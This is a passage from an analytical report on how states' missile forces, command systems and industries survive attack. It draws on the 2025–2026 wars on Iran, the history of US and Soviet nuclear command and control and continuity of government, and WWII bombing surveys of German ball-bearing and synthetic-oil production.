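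Surprise could greatly favor the attacker. Iraq had months of warning in 1990, and Serbian air defense units left their known garrisons around the time of the first strikes. A country attacked without warning might have most of its launchers in their garages, as in Lieber and Press's model. A nuclear attacker would also have prepared for years and would have better sensors than those of 1999. It would be unlikely to hold back to avoid hitting civilian trucks.

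Control of the air gave the hunters a large advantage that an attacker would not have at first over Russia or China. Aircraft circled over western Iraq day and night. Before aircraft could do the same over a large nuclear power, the attacker would have to defeat its air defenses, which would give the launchers time to scatter. Satellites avoid this problem but leave gaps in coverage. The search areas would also be far larger than Kosovo, which is only about 11,000 square kilometers.

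Exaggerated claims would be more dangerous for a nuclear attacker than they were for the coalition or NATO. Many of the mistaken reports in 1991 and 1999 came from crews who had hit something and honestly misidentified it. The coalition could correct its count when another Scud arrived. A government planning a disarming strike would have to decide beforehand whether the objects on its target list were launchers, decoys or fuel trucks, and it might first learn of a mistake when a nuclear weapon exploded in one of its own cities.

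## The wars on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days and hunted its mobile launchers from the air. According to reports at the time, Israel destroyed about half of Iran's roughly 400 launchers. Fabian Hoffmann estimated for CEPA that Iran still fired 500 to 600 ballistic missiles. Losing half the launchers in twelve days means losing about 5.6 percent of the remaining ones each day. At that rate, Israel would have needed almost five months for a 90 percent chance of destroying all 400, and longer if it destroyed the easiest ones to find first.

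On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran together. They killed many of its leaders on the first day and bombed its launchers, missile bases and weapons factories until a ceasefire on April 8. No other recent war comes as close to a combined blow against a state's ability to retaliate and to recover, although this one took almost six weeks.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

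Iran's leaders could see that the United States had assembled its largest force in the region in decades, but the attackers led them to believe that no strike was imminent. On the night of the attack, Israel's chief of general staff drove home in his official car and returned to headquarters without it, so that satellite images of the site would look ordinary. Iranian officials kept meeting in person, and the opening strikes hit three of their gatherings within half a minute.

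The dead included Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, along with the chief of the general staff, the defense minister and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that runs Iran's missile program. In *After Khamenei*, Vatanka (2026) finds it striking that Khamenei had publicly warned of foreign infiltration in his security services, yet convened his war cabinet at his own office, the most obvious place. Iran had deputies for all these men, but it had put so many senior people in a few rooms that a handful of bombs could kill many of them at once, a common-cause failure.

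Iran was retaliating by the next day, March 1, when one of its drones killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Hoffmann estimates that Iran launched 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days, at least as many as in the whole June war. Vatanka reports that a three-man council took over the supreme leader's powers within hours, as Article 111 of the constitution requires. On March 8 the Assembly of Experts, the 88 senior clerics who choose a permanent successor, elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba, although Vatanka had doubted that they could meet under bombardment. The strike that killed Khamenei had also injured Mojtaba. Iran's forces kept firing throughout the eight days it had no supreme leader.

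### Mosaic defense

The Revolutionary Guard had long planned to fight without central command. It developed this doctrine, known as mosaic defense, after watching American forces bring down Iraq's highly centralized government in 2003. The Guard gave each province its own command, with troops, weapons and plans, so that an enemy who destroyed the headquarters in Tehran would still face many smaller forces. A missile unit that already has its targets and permission to fire does not need a new order for every launch.

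The pattern of Iranian fire in March 2026 fits this doctrine. Hoffmann found the launches smaller, more unevenly spaced and less coordinated than in June 2025. He presumed that small units were carrying out strike plans approved in advance, and sometimes acting on their own initiative. Rinder and Tabatabai (2026), in *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?*, see no obvious paralysis after Khamenei's death and note that Iran's response intensified over the following days. But press reports in late March described leaders who could barely make decisions, with broken communications and internal power struggles. Both accounts can be true, because units with standing orders can keep firing while their superiors are cut off or quarreling.

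Delegation made the attacks less effective, though. Scattered launches are easier to intercept than a large salvo. Iran fired about 650 missiles at Israel before the ceasefire, and only about 66 got past the defenses. Delegation also weakens control. In 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Guard's foreign operations. According to Rinder and Tabatabai, his successor gave Iraqi militias more freedom, and they became less responsive to Tehran.

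The killings did not bring down the government either, although President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had urged Iranians to seize power. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, argues that the more important result was a further concentration of power in the Revolutionary Guard. The state kept replacing the officials it lost. Another strike killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, within weeks, and two men have held the post since.

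### How many launchers survived

Five weeks into the war, CNN reported that US intelligence assessed about half of Iran's launchers to be intact (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). Israeli officers put the share still operational at 20 to 25 percent. A month later, the reported American estimates were higher.

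| Estimate, 2026 | Share of prewar launchers remaining | Launchers trapped underground |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli military, early April | 20 to 25% | Left out |
| US intelligence, early April | About 50% | Apparently included |
| US intelligence, early May, reported by The New York Times | About 70% | Not stated |
| US intelligence, early May, reported by The Washington Post | About 75% | Not stated |

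Most of the disagreement in April was about which launchers to count. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* explains that Israel stopped counting a launcher if aircraft had attacked the tunnel it was in, while the United States still counted it. If that was the only difference, 25 to 30 percent of Iran's launchers were stuck underground. The Israeli figure is a better guide to what Iran could fire that week, and the American figure to what it might fire after digging those launchers out.

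All these figures came from anonymous officials, and the Trump administration rejected the American ones. A Pentagon spokesman called the CNN report "completely wrong". But the administration mostly cited the number of launches, which had fallen by 90 percent, rather than the number of surviving launchers.

### Tunnels, blocked entrances and bulldozers

Iran spent decades digging its underground missile bases, networks of tunnels that hold missiles and mobile launchers. An attacker can try to destroy the chambers with bunker-busting bombs, collapse the entrances, or keep drones overhead and strike launchers as they come out. A New York Times report, carried in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), says that American commanders had a limited supply of bunker busters and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. They therefore sealed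 the entrances at many sites.

A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire, but it may be undamaged, and a crew with bulldozers can dig it out. The attackers therefore began bombing the bulldozers too. The number of usable launchers then depended on whether aircraft closed entrances faster than crews could reopen them.

Suppose crews need two weeks on average to dig out an entrance, and a reopened entrance lasts three and a half days before another strike closes it. While the bombing continues, a fifth of the entrances are open at any moment. When it stops, the crews keep digging and no more entrances are closed, so about 89 percent are open after four weeks. These times are invented to fit the reported figures, but they show that the share of launchers able to get out can more than quadruple in a month without Iran building any new ones.

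By about four weeks after the ceasefire, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, and about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities nationwide were at least partly working, according to assessments described in Oman Observer. Repair speed varied between sites. The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes satellite images of one base in western Iran that show damaged entrances in March and, a few weeks later, rebuilt entrances and newly paved roads. At Dezful, excavation was still under way months after Israeli strikes had buried the entrances.

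But digging cannot account for the whole change if the American estimate in April already included the trapped launchers. In that case, reopening the tunnels would have raised only the Israeli figure, yet the American one also rose, from about 50 percent to 70 or 75. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers, or analysts may have realized that some of the wrecks were decoys. The April estimate may also have left out some of the trapped launchers, since CNN reported only that it "may include" them.

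### The case that the hunt succeeded

Hoffmann, writing for CEPA early in the war, thought Israel was repeating its success of June 2025. American and Israeli channels had published dozens of videos of launchers being hit, and the Israeli Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 300. The forces searching for launchers had advantages that aircrews lacked over Iraq in 1991. Drones could apparently watch the tunnel exits for long periods with little risk, and prewar intelligence had probably identified the storage bases and the routes out of them. Hoffmann also thought Iran had made the search easier by keeping its missiles in large bunkers. This gave up dispersal for hardening and left the drones with fewer places to watch.

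Iranian fire fell steeply. Iran fired an average of more than 100 ballistic missiles a day in the first six days, and on March 19 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that missile attacks on American forces had dropped by 90 percent since the start of the war. Hoffmann attributed the early decline mainly to the loss of launchers. The decline meant that the Gulf states could expect to get through the war without running out of interceptors.

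Blocked tunnels would reduce the rate of fire just as destroyed launchers would. If only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers could get out, and they fired as often as before, launches would fall by 75 to 80 percent even if the rest sat undamaged in tunnels. For launches to fall by 90 percent, the remaining crews would have to fire half as often or less, perhaps to avoid being found or to save missiles. CNN's sources said that Iranian crews had also succeeded in firing and then moving before aircraft could find them.

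The claim of 300 destroyed launchers is also hard to reconcile with the later estimates. If those 300 were the 25 to 30 percent that Iran had lost by May, it must have started the war with 1,000 to 1,200, far more than the 200 or so that supposedly survived the June war. Range may explain part of the gap, since Iran could reach Israel in 2025 only with medium-range missiles but could use shorter-range ones against the Gulf states in 2026. Some of the 300 may also have been decoys, duplicate reports or repairable damage, as many of NATO's claims over Kosovo were. Even so, the videos alone suggest more confirmed hits than in the 1991 hunt. The 2026 campaign was very successful at suppressing launches, but its success at destroying launchers is much more doubtful.

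### Missile factories and their suppliers

The attackers also tried to stop Iran from replacing what it lost. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) reports that Israel and the United States targeted more than 40 ballistic-missile industry sites between 2024 and 2026, along with nearly 20 for cruise missiles and more than 20 for drones. They concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion, guidance and final assembly, and also hit universities and carbon-fiber, steel and aluminum plants. In April Hegseth announced that the strikes had finished destroying Iran's defense industry.

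By November Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its prewar rate, according to a Western official cited by Bloomberg (Croucher, 2026, *How Iran can still build missiles*). Its biggest missile plants were still out of action. Croucher attributes the output to parts Iran had stockpiled before the war and others it could still buy abroad. Lamson likewise thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from finished components, but would have to rebuild a severely damaged industry to make new components and improve its designs.

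Western intelligence assessments suggest that Iran preserved key weapons factories, according to The Jerusalem Post's October article *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. The production rate cannot yet confirm this, because a stockpile of parts for 1,000 missiles would last 20 months at 50 missiles a month. If output holds steady after that, the parts must be coming from Iran's factories or foreign suppliers.

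Some of Iran's capacity to recover lay with suppliers in other countries, where the attackers could use sanctions and blockades but not airstrikes. In the chain that Croucher reconstructs from American sanctions and court records, a broker buys a part from its maker and sells it to a front company, often in Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. A shipping firm relabels the part, and an Iranian purchasing company passes it to the missile industry. The goods include Chinese propellant chemicals, sensors and machine tools.

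### Conventional bombs against a state without nuclear weapons

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could risk leaving some of its missile launchers intact. The missiles that got through to Israel before the April ceasefire killed 24 people. The war is therefore evidence of how many launchers can survive a long air campaign, but not of whether the prospect of surviving nuclear missiles would have deterred the attack. A nuclear state might also be less willing to let scattered units fire on their own, which would make it more vulnerable than Iran was to an attack on its leaders.

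The attackers used only conventional weapons, and these were in short supply. Oman Observer reports that the United States used roughly 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors. The Tomahawks equaled about ten years of purchases. Nuclear weapons could have crushed many of the tunnels that conventional bombs only sealed, so the survival of 70 percent of Iran's launchers does not predict how many would survive a nuclear first strike.

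The attackers also chose not to invade. Allied troops ended the V-2 launches by overrunning the firing areas, but nobody occupied the ground around Dezful or Kermanshah. The bombing of the missile industry stopped in April, and Iranian crews could then dig out tunnels in relative safety. It is unknown whether they could have kept reopening them through another six months of strikes.

In other respects Iran was an easier target than Russia or China would be. It had no missile submarines, and its air defenses were so weak by the end of March that American B-52s, which are large, slow bombers, were flying over its territory.

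### Iran in early December 2026

The war has not ended. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end it, but the truce collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States restored its blockade of Iranian ports. Large-scale bombing has not resumed. In November American forces carried out small strikes around the strait, while Iran attacked tankers and sent drones and missiles at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. Traffic through the strait was about 65 percent below its prewar level in mid-November.

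Mojtaba Khamenei remains supreme leader. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026) described him as in hiding and passing decisions through intermediaries, which was slow but left him in charge of strategy. In November, President Masoud Pezeshkian said the supreme leader had delegated special powers to the government, according to Dunya News' *Mojtaba Khamenei empowers Iranian govt to negotiate with US* (2026). Later that month, Khamenei reorganized the security services, whose failures the war had exposed. The state is functioning, but it is much poorer. Its spokesperson put the cost of the first 40 days at $270 billion, about 90 percent of a year's output.

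American intelligence now puts Iran's arsenal at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, or about half the prewar number according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that officials have low confidence in the estimate, because it is hard to track how many missiles are ready to launch or in storage. Around the start of April, a briefing to the Israeli cabinet put the remainder at only 300 to 400, according to Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. Even at the full prewar rate of about 100 a month, new production could have raised that to only about 1,100 by mid-November. Unless the new estimate is much too high, the briefing must have missed many missiles or left out those behind blocked entrances.

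Iran's nuclear program also survived in part. In May, Rinder and Tabatabai wrote that Iran still had its scientists and enough highly enriched uranium for 10 to 12 bombs. Iran had held back from building them partly for fear of inviting an attack, and Rinder and Tabatabai think that reason no longer applies.

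## Plans, drills and real tests of continuity of government and command

Iranian missile units kept firing under standing orders in March 2026. Most nuclear states give their crews much less freedom to fire. A missile submarine that survives a first strike normally does not launch until it receives an order its crew accepts as genuine, so an attacker who could block that order could prevent the launch without finding the submarine.

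Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on, send and carry out a nuclear order. Continuity of government means the arrangements that keep lawful authority working after the loss of leaders or a capital. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the "always/never rule", which requires that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Many of the backups that help ensure the weapons work when ordered also make it harder to ensure that they never work without an order.

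### From warning to launch

Retaliation depends on five links. Sensors detect the attack, someone with authority decides on a response, codes show that the order is genuine, a message reaches the weapons, and crews launch them. If each link worked 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would work 59 percent of the time. Giving every link an equally reliable backup that fails independently would raise this to 95 percent.

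The United States watches for missile attacks with infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that later pick up the warheads. Hays reports that the Pentagon called for two independent kinds of evidence after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) describes a false alarm that occurred because someone had put exercise tapes into the computers. President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that night that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when an aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

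The power to decide passes down a line of succession, from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. When nearly all of them gather in one room, as they do for the State of the Union address, one cabinet member stays away as the designated survivor. The government also has bunkers outside Washington, including Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, and converted Boeing 747s that serve as flying command posts. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, thought the Soviet Union could not target such an aircraft in flight. The aircraft was quite vulnerable on its runway, since a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within 10 minutes. The Air Force therefore kept another command plane, Looking Glass, in the air around the clock from 1961, with a general on board.

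A nuclear launch order is a short encrypted message in a fixed format. Crews check its codes against ones they already hold, and at least two people must take part in any task involving a nuclear weapon. The president's documents travel in a satchel, later nicknamed the football. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that Eisenhower showed it to Kennedy the day before the 1961 inauguration, and that it held emergency orders ready for a signature. After an attack on Washington, a surviving cabinet secretary might have lawful authority but no way to prove it to the crews.

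Submarines are the hardest weapons to reach with orders. In peacetime they listen to large radio stations on shore, which would not survive long in a nuclear war. A relay aircraft can repeat the order through a wire antenna several miles long, and the submarine receives it through an antenna trailed just below the surface. The US Navy now uses the E-6B as its relay aircraft. The E-6B also serves as an alternate command post, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centers are disabled.

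Losing communications affects each weapon differently. American bombers that take off on warning fly to a waiting area and turn back if no order comes, so cutting their communications stops the attack. A submarine can wait for days or weeks, which gives the survivors time to repair a transmitter or find another aircraft to relay orders.

### What the drills found

From the mid-1950s, a secret helicopter unit stood by in Pennsylvania to carry the president from the White House lawn to a mountain bunker. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* reports that the unit posed as a rescue squadron and that only the pilots and the base commander knew its real purpose.

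By the late 1970s such arrangements had decayed. In *Memorandum From Crisis Management Staff to the President's Assistant for National Security* (1977), White House staff told Brzezinski they had found the emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date". A drill that March had gone badly, but according to documents at the National Security Archive, another in July went quickly and precisely.

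Moving the president's successors was harder. According to a declassified briefing at the National Security Archive, there were too few helicopters, so some would have to collect several officials. In one test, a stand-in for the attorney general took eight minutes to get from the office into the air. If a submarine's missile needed 10 minutes to arrive, and the evacuation began at the moment of launch, the helicopter would have had two minutes to escape, enough to cover 8 kilometers at 240 kilometers an hour. The briefers doubted that it would clear the lethal radius.

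In a letter also held at the National Security Archive, John Macy, the first director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, called a later exercise very successful and promised to hold one at least twice a year. But he also listed problems with the timing of evacuation, the choice of successors, their dispersal and their support afterwards, and helicopters were still under study.

Burr (2012) describes a top secret Pentagon history that found American command systems deeply vulnerable through the 1970s. One report it drew on concluded that a president could try to escape an attack or try to command the forces, but could not do both. While running to a helicopter, the president would be away from the conference call on which the decision depends.

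The plans also assume that officials will leave when told to. The journalist Garrett Graff said in an interview carried by KSMU (2018) that people chosen to survive struggled with the thought that their colleagues and families might die. Drills can measure how long an evacuation takes, but they don't test whether officials would leave their families in danger, because the participants know that their families are safe.

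### The weakest part of the arsenal

Around 1980 several analysts concluded that an attacker could disable command systems far more easily than the weapons themselves. The International Institute for Strategic Studies doubted that leaders could keep full control after 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, according to the 1980 newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued that control would break down early even if both sides avoided attacking each other's command systems.

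Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could incapacitate the other's command system, and thought 1 percent would probably be enough. For an arsenal of 10,000 warheads, 1 to 5 percent is 100 to 500. Blair, in *Strategic Command and Control*, traced three decades of backup channels and survival tactics and found that serious weaknesses remained. National Security Archive's *Foreign Relations Volume Illuminates National Security Policymaking During Carter Presidency* cites officials' concern that such weaknesses could make American retaliation "virtually impossible".

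Most of this literature concerned coordinated control, which is much easier to destroy than every means of retaliation. Ashton Carter illustrated the difference with an invented limited war that would end as planned only if all eight steps went right. With a 10 percent chance of failure at each step, the plan worked 43 percent of the time. A failure did not simply stop the war, and some failures could have led to a larger one. Steinbruner expected substantial numbers of weapons to survive an attack on the command system. Their crews might fire late, at the wrong targets or without coordination, but the attacker's cities would still be in danger.

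Ashton Carter nonetheless thought it difficult to guarantee even a simple prearranged retaliatory strike. An attack on the command system therefore had a real but unknown chance of preventing retaliation. It also carried a risk for the attacker, because killing the enemy's leaders would remove the people able to order a ceasefire.

### 11 September 2001 and Kyiv in 2022

Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001 killed no one in the US presidential line of succession, but they tested whether its members could communicate with each other. The government activated its continuity plan, according to The Black Vault's *Continuity of Government*. President George W. Bush was in Florida, and Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. The 9/11 Commission later found that their telephone line kept cutting out and that Bush could not reach some senior officials for a time.

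The most serious failure occurred lower in the chain of command. Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, but only after the last of the four had crashed. The order reached air defense commanders, who did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Cheney believed the pilots had received it. This happened with most of the country's communications intact. A nuclear order would go through dedicated channels to crews who practice constantly, whereas nobody had rehearsed shooting down airliners over American cities. But a nuclear attack would also do far more damage to those channels.

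On February 24, 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and tried to seize its capital, Kyiv. Airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside the city, while armored columns advanced from Belarus and a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems. Ukraine's parliament still met that day and approved martial law. President Volodymyr Zelensky refused to leave, and the next evening he released a video of himself outdoors in the government district with the prime minister and senior aides. Mobile phones and the internet kept working in most of the country. Russian forces withdrew from the Kyiv region about five weeks after arriving.

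The Ukrainian leaders stayed together in the capital, the opposite of what American plans prescribe. This showed soldiers and civilians that the state was still working, which a message from a distant bunker might not have done, but it also left the leaders exposed to a single large bomb. The episode is good evidence that a government under attack can keep its authority, but it provides little information about surviving a nuclear strike. Iran's loss of its supreme leader in 2026 was a harsher test.

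### Orders given in advance

A government that cannot count on its leaders surviving can give some orders in advance. Eisenhower did this in May 1957, when he authorized a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no way to consult the president (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The permission lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. It applied to nuclear attacks on the United States and major assaults on American forces abroad, and its wording did not clearly exclude conventional assaults.

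Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself, worried that someone might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions. Documents at the National Security Archive show that advance authorization continued under President Johnson. Some of the most important wording is still secret. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the sentence about a nuclear attack that cuts off the Joint Chiefs breaks off before stating what the bomber commander may do.

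Britain's letters of last resort delegate less authority, and do so later. Each new prime minister writes the same letter to the commanders of all four missile submarines, and the crews lock it in a safe. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, hold fire, decide for himself or join an allied navy. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Before opening the letter, a commander reportedly makes several checks, including listening for BBC Radio 4. British crews can fire without a code from shore, so they could still do so if London were destroyed. A hidden submarine can keep listening long after an attack, which gives its commander time to avoid a mistake.

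### Perimeter

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as more limited than the automatic trigger for retaliation portrayed by Winter-Levy and popular accounts. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If sensors indicated an attack, the political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff would probably confer by telephone. They could then send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything. The general staff would wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

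The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the general staff's main command post were gone. One way to send that order was through Perimeter, whose rockets would transmit the launch command to individual silos, bypassing any headquarters in between. The missile force had good reason to want such a bypass, since its central command post near Moscow is only 30 meters underground, according to Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

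It is disputed whether a machine could ever replace the people at the reserve post. In a 1985 document published in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a Communist Party official complained that a proposal for a fully automatic system had received too little attention, and wanted to switch the system on in a crisis and notify the enemy. Podvig concludes that the leadership never adopted the idea.

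*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said that it had explored such triggers but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said that it had deployed one for use only in crises. A RAND analysis also describes Dead Hand as automated. The 1985 complaint is stronger evidence than these recollections, because an official would be unlikely to ask for a system that already existed, though it doesn't rule out a later change. The rockets and the reserve post are well established, but a fully automatic trigger probably never went into service.

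Waiting for explosions before retaliating made false alarms less dangerous. Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military-industrial commission, wrote in notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that an order to retaliate could come only after the first explosions. If so, the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 could not have led to a launch by themselves. Russia's current doctrine allows a response to reliable data on a missile launch, but Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders too little time to decide before the first warheads land.

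### Guaranteed retaliation and mistaken launch

Steinbruner called preventing unauthorized use negative control, and ensuring that forces will carry out a genuine order positive control. A simple model shows how the two conflict. Suppose that an attack has a 50 percent chance of killing or cutting off each person who can order retaliation, that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of ordering retaliation by mistake in a crisis, and that all these events are independent.

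| Who can order a launch | Chance that someone still can after an attack | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any one of seven people | 99% | 7 in 1,000 |
| Any two of seven, acting together | 94% | 1 in 48,000 |

Giving the power to seven people makes retaliation almost certain but multiplies the risk of a mistake by seven. Requiring two of them to agree makes retaliation more likely and a mistake less likely than relying on a single leader, provided that two survivors can reach each other and that their mistakes are independent. If all seven see the same false warning, requiring a second person to agree adds little protection.

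Conditions on the authority help more, because they limit when a mistake can matter. Eisenhower's commanders could use it only when they were out of contact with the president, and the Soviet reserve post needed both a preliminary command and confirmed explosions before it could act. Each condition can also block retaliation for a real attack, for example if the leaders die before sending the preliminary command.

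Steinbruner noted that alerts in a crisis move forces toward positive control, through changes that no central authority can fully direct. These changes happen when a false alarm is most believable. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* places the greater danger outside the United States, in countries whose command systems are becoming more vulnerable and which may take risky steps to protect them. States with survivable submarines have less reason to take those steps because they can wait for better information.

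### Shared systems and modernization

Backups are still exposed to common-cause failures. Hays points out that many important American facilities are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one attack or natural disaster could affect several at once. The E-6B aircraft saves money by doing three jobs, but a fault in that fleet would weaken all three. Satellites that carry nuclear orders also carry ordinary military traffic, so an enemy who attacked them in a conventional war could damage nuclear command without meaning to.

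The United States is now replacing much of the system. The Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract in 2024 for successors to its 747 command posts, and in 2025 the Space Force ordered the first two satellites of a new strategic communications network for $2.8 billion. Missile warning is moving from a few large satellites to many smaller ones in different orbits. This dispersal makes the network harder to destroy, but not all of the new satellites have passed the strict certification that the old ones did, so a president may have to decide how much to trust a warning that comes only from them. Digital equipment is also replacing analog equipment that was immune to some cyberattacks.

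Hays finds that responsibility for this work is divided among too many organizations. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate command and control systems. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* argues that modernization should put more weight on preventing accidents and unwise use than Cold War designs did. Russia is modernizing too. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was.

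In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, is more worried about AI in the intelligence and planning systems that inform those decisions. Several offices relying on the same model could pass the same faulty analysis to the president, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

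## Bombing surveys and economic studies of industry and recovery

A country can retaliate with a single submarine, but to recover it needs food, fuel, machinery and transport. Some of the best evidence on how an industrial economy responds to sustained attack comes from Germany in the Second World War. Investigators for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) followed the Allied armies in, inspected several hundred plants and cities, questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders, and found production records in barns, private houses, a hen house and two coffins.

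### Ball bearings

In December 1942 the head of the US Army Air Forces ordered a study of which German industries to bomb. The officers and civilians who did it knew that Germany could draw on stocks, start spare plants and cut inessential uses. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, they therefore tried to estimate how long the loss of each industry would take to weaken German forces at the front. If it took too long, Germany would have time to adjust.

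Ball bearings, which let shafts and wheels turn with little friction, came second on the planners' target list, after aircraft. All high-speed machinery needed them, and plants at Schweinfurt in Bavaria made about half of the Axis supply. American and British experts believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical and that smaller plants could make only specialized types. The planners expected the effects of bombing to begin within about a month.

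On August 17, 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 were lost. In September the plants there produced 35 percent of what they had made before the raid. A second raid on October 14 again did severe damage, but 62 of the 228 bombers were lost. At that rate of loss, five raids would have left about a fifth of the force, and the Americans did not return for four months.

During the pause, the German government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials and began spreading production over more sites. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, manufacturers drew on substantial stocks, and Germany went on importing bearings from Sweden. By the autumn of 1944, output was back to its earlier level despite further raids. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found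 no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

The economist Mancur Olson later argued that the planners had confused essential goods with essential uses. According to VoxEU, many German machines contained ball bearings where plain ones would do, so substituting plain bearings left more ball bearings for the machines that needed them. Even modest savings of this kind greatly reduce a shortage. Suppose that output falls to 35 percent of normal and then recovers steadily over a year. If factories need as many bearings as before, the total shortfall is almost four months' normal supply. If they can do without a third of them, the shortage ends after about six months and totals less than one month's supply, which a fairly small stock can cover.

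Aircraft makers recovered in a similar way. American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on their plants in the last week of February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. But Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, cites German estimates that dispersal reduced the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. The new aircraft did little to restore the air force, which was running out of experienced pilots and fuel.

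The American investigators thought Germany adapted easily because much of its industry had worked only a single shift. Historians have since criticized their picture of a half-mobilized economy. Germany could also adapt by passing losses on to civilians. British analysts compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. According to Harrison, bombing reduced total output in the heavily bombed towns by 13.7 percent but war production by only 6 percent.

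### Synthetic oil and the railways

Germany had far more trouble replacing its synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal. The plants produced 316,000 tons a month before the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, and 17,000 tons in September. Aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany used as many as 350,000 workers to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants, and the repairs were fast. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and once restarted two days after an attack. But Allied bombers attacked Leuna 22 times over a year, flying 6,552 sorties, and held its output to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

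Bearing production could move into scattered workshops, but engineers could not easily break up a synthetic oil plant, which was huge and complex. Other industries depended on the same plants. Germany's largest synthetic rubber factory lost its output because it needed hydrogen from the Leuna plant. Nitrogen production fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000, and munitions makers began mixing rock salt into the explosive in shells. Germany had few alternatives to synthetic fuel, which was already a substitute for the natural oil it lacked. In early 1945 the German army massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians on the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of gasoline and the Russians overran them.

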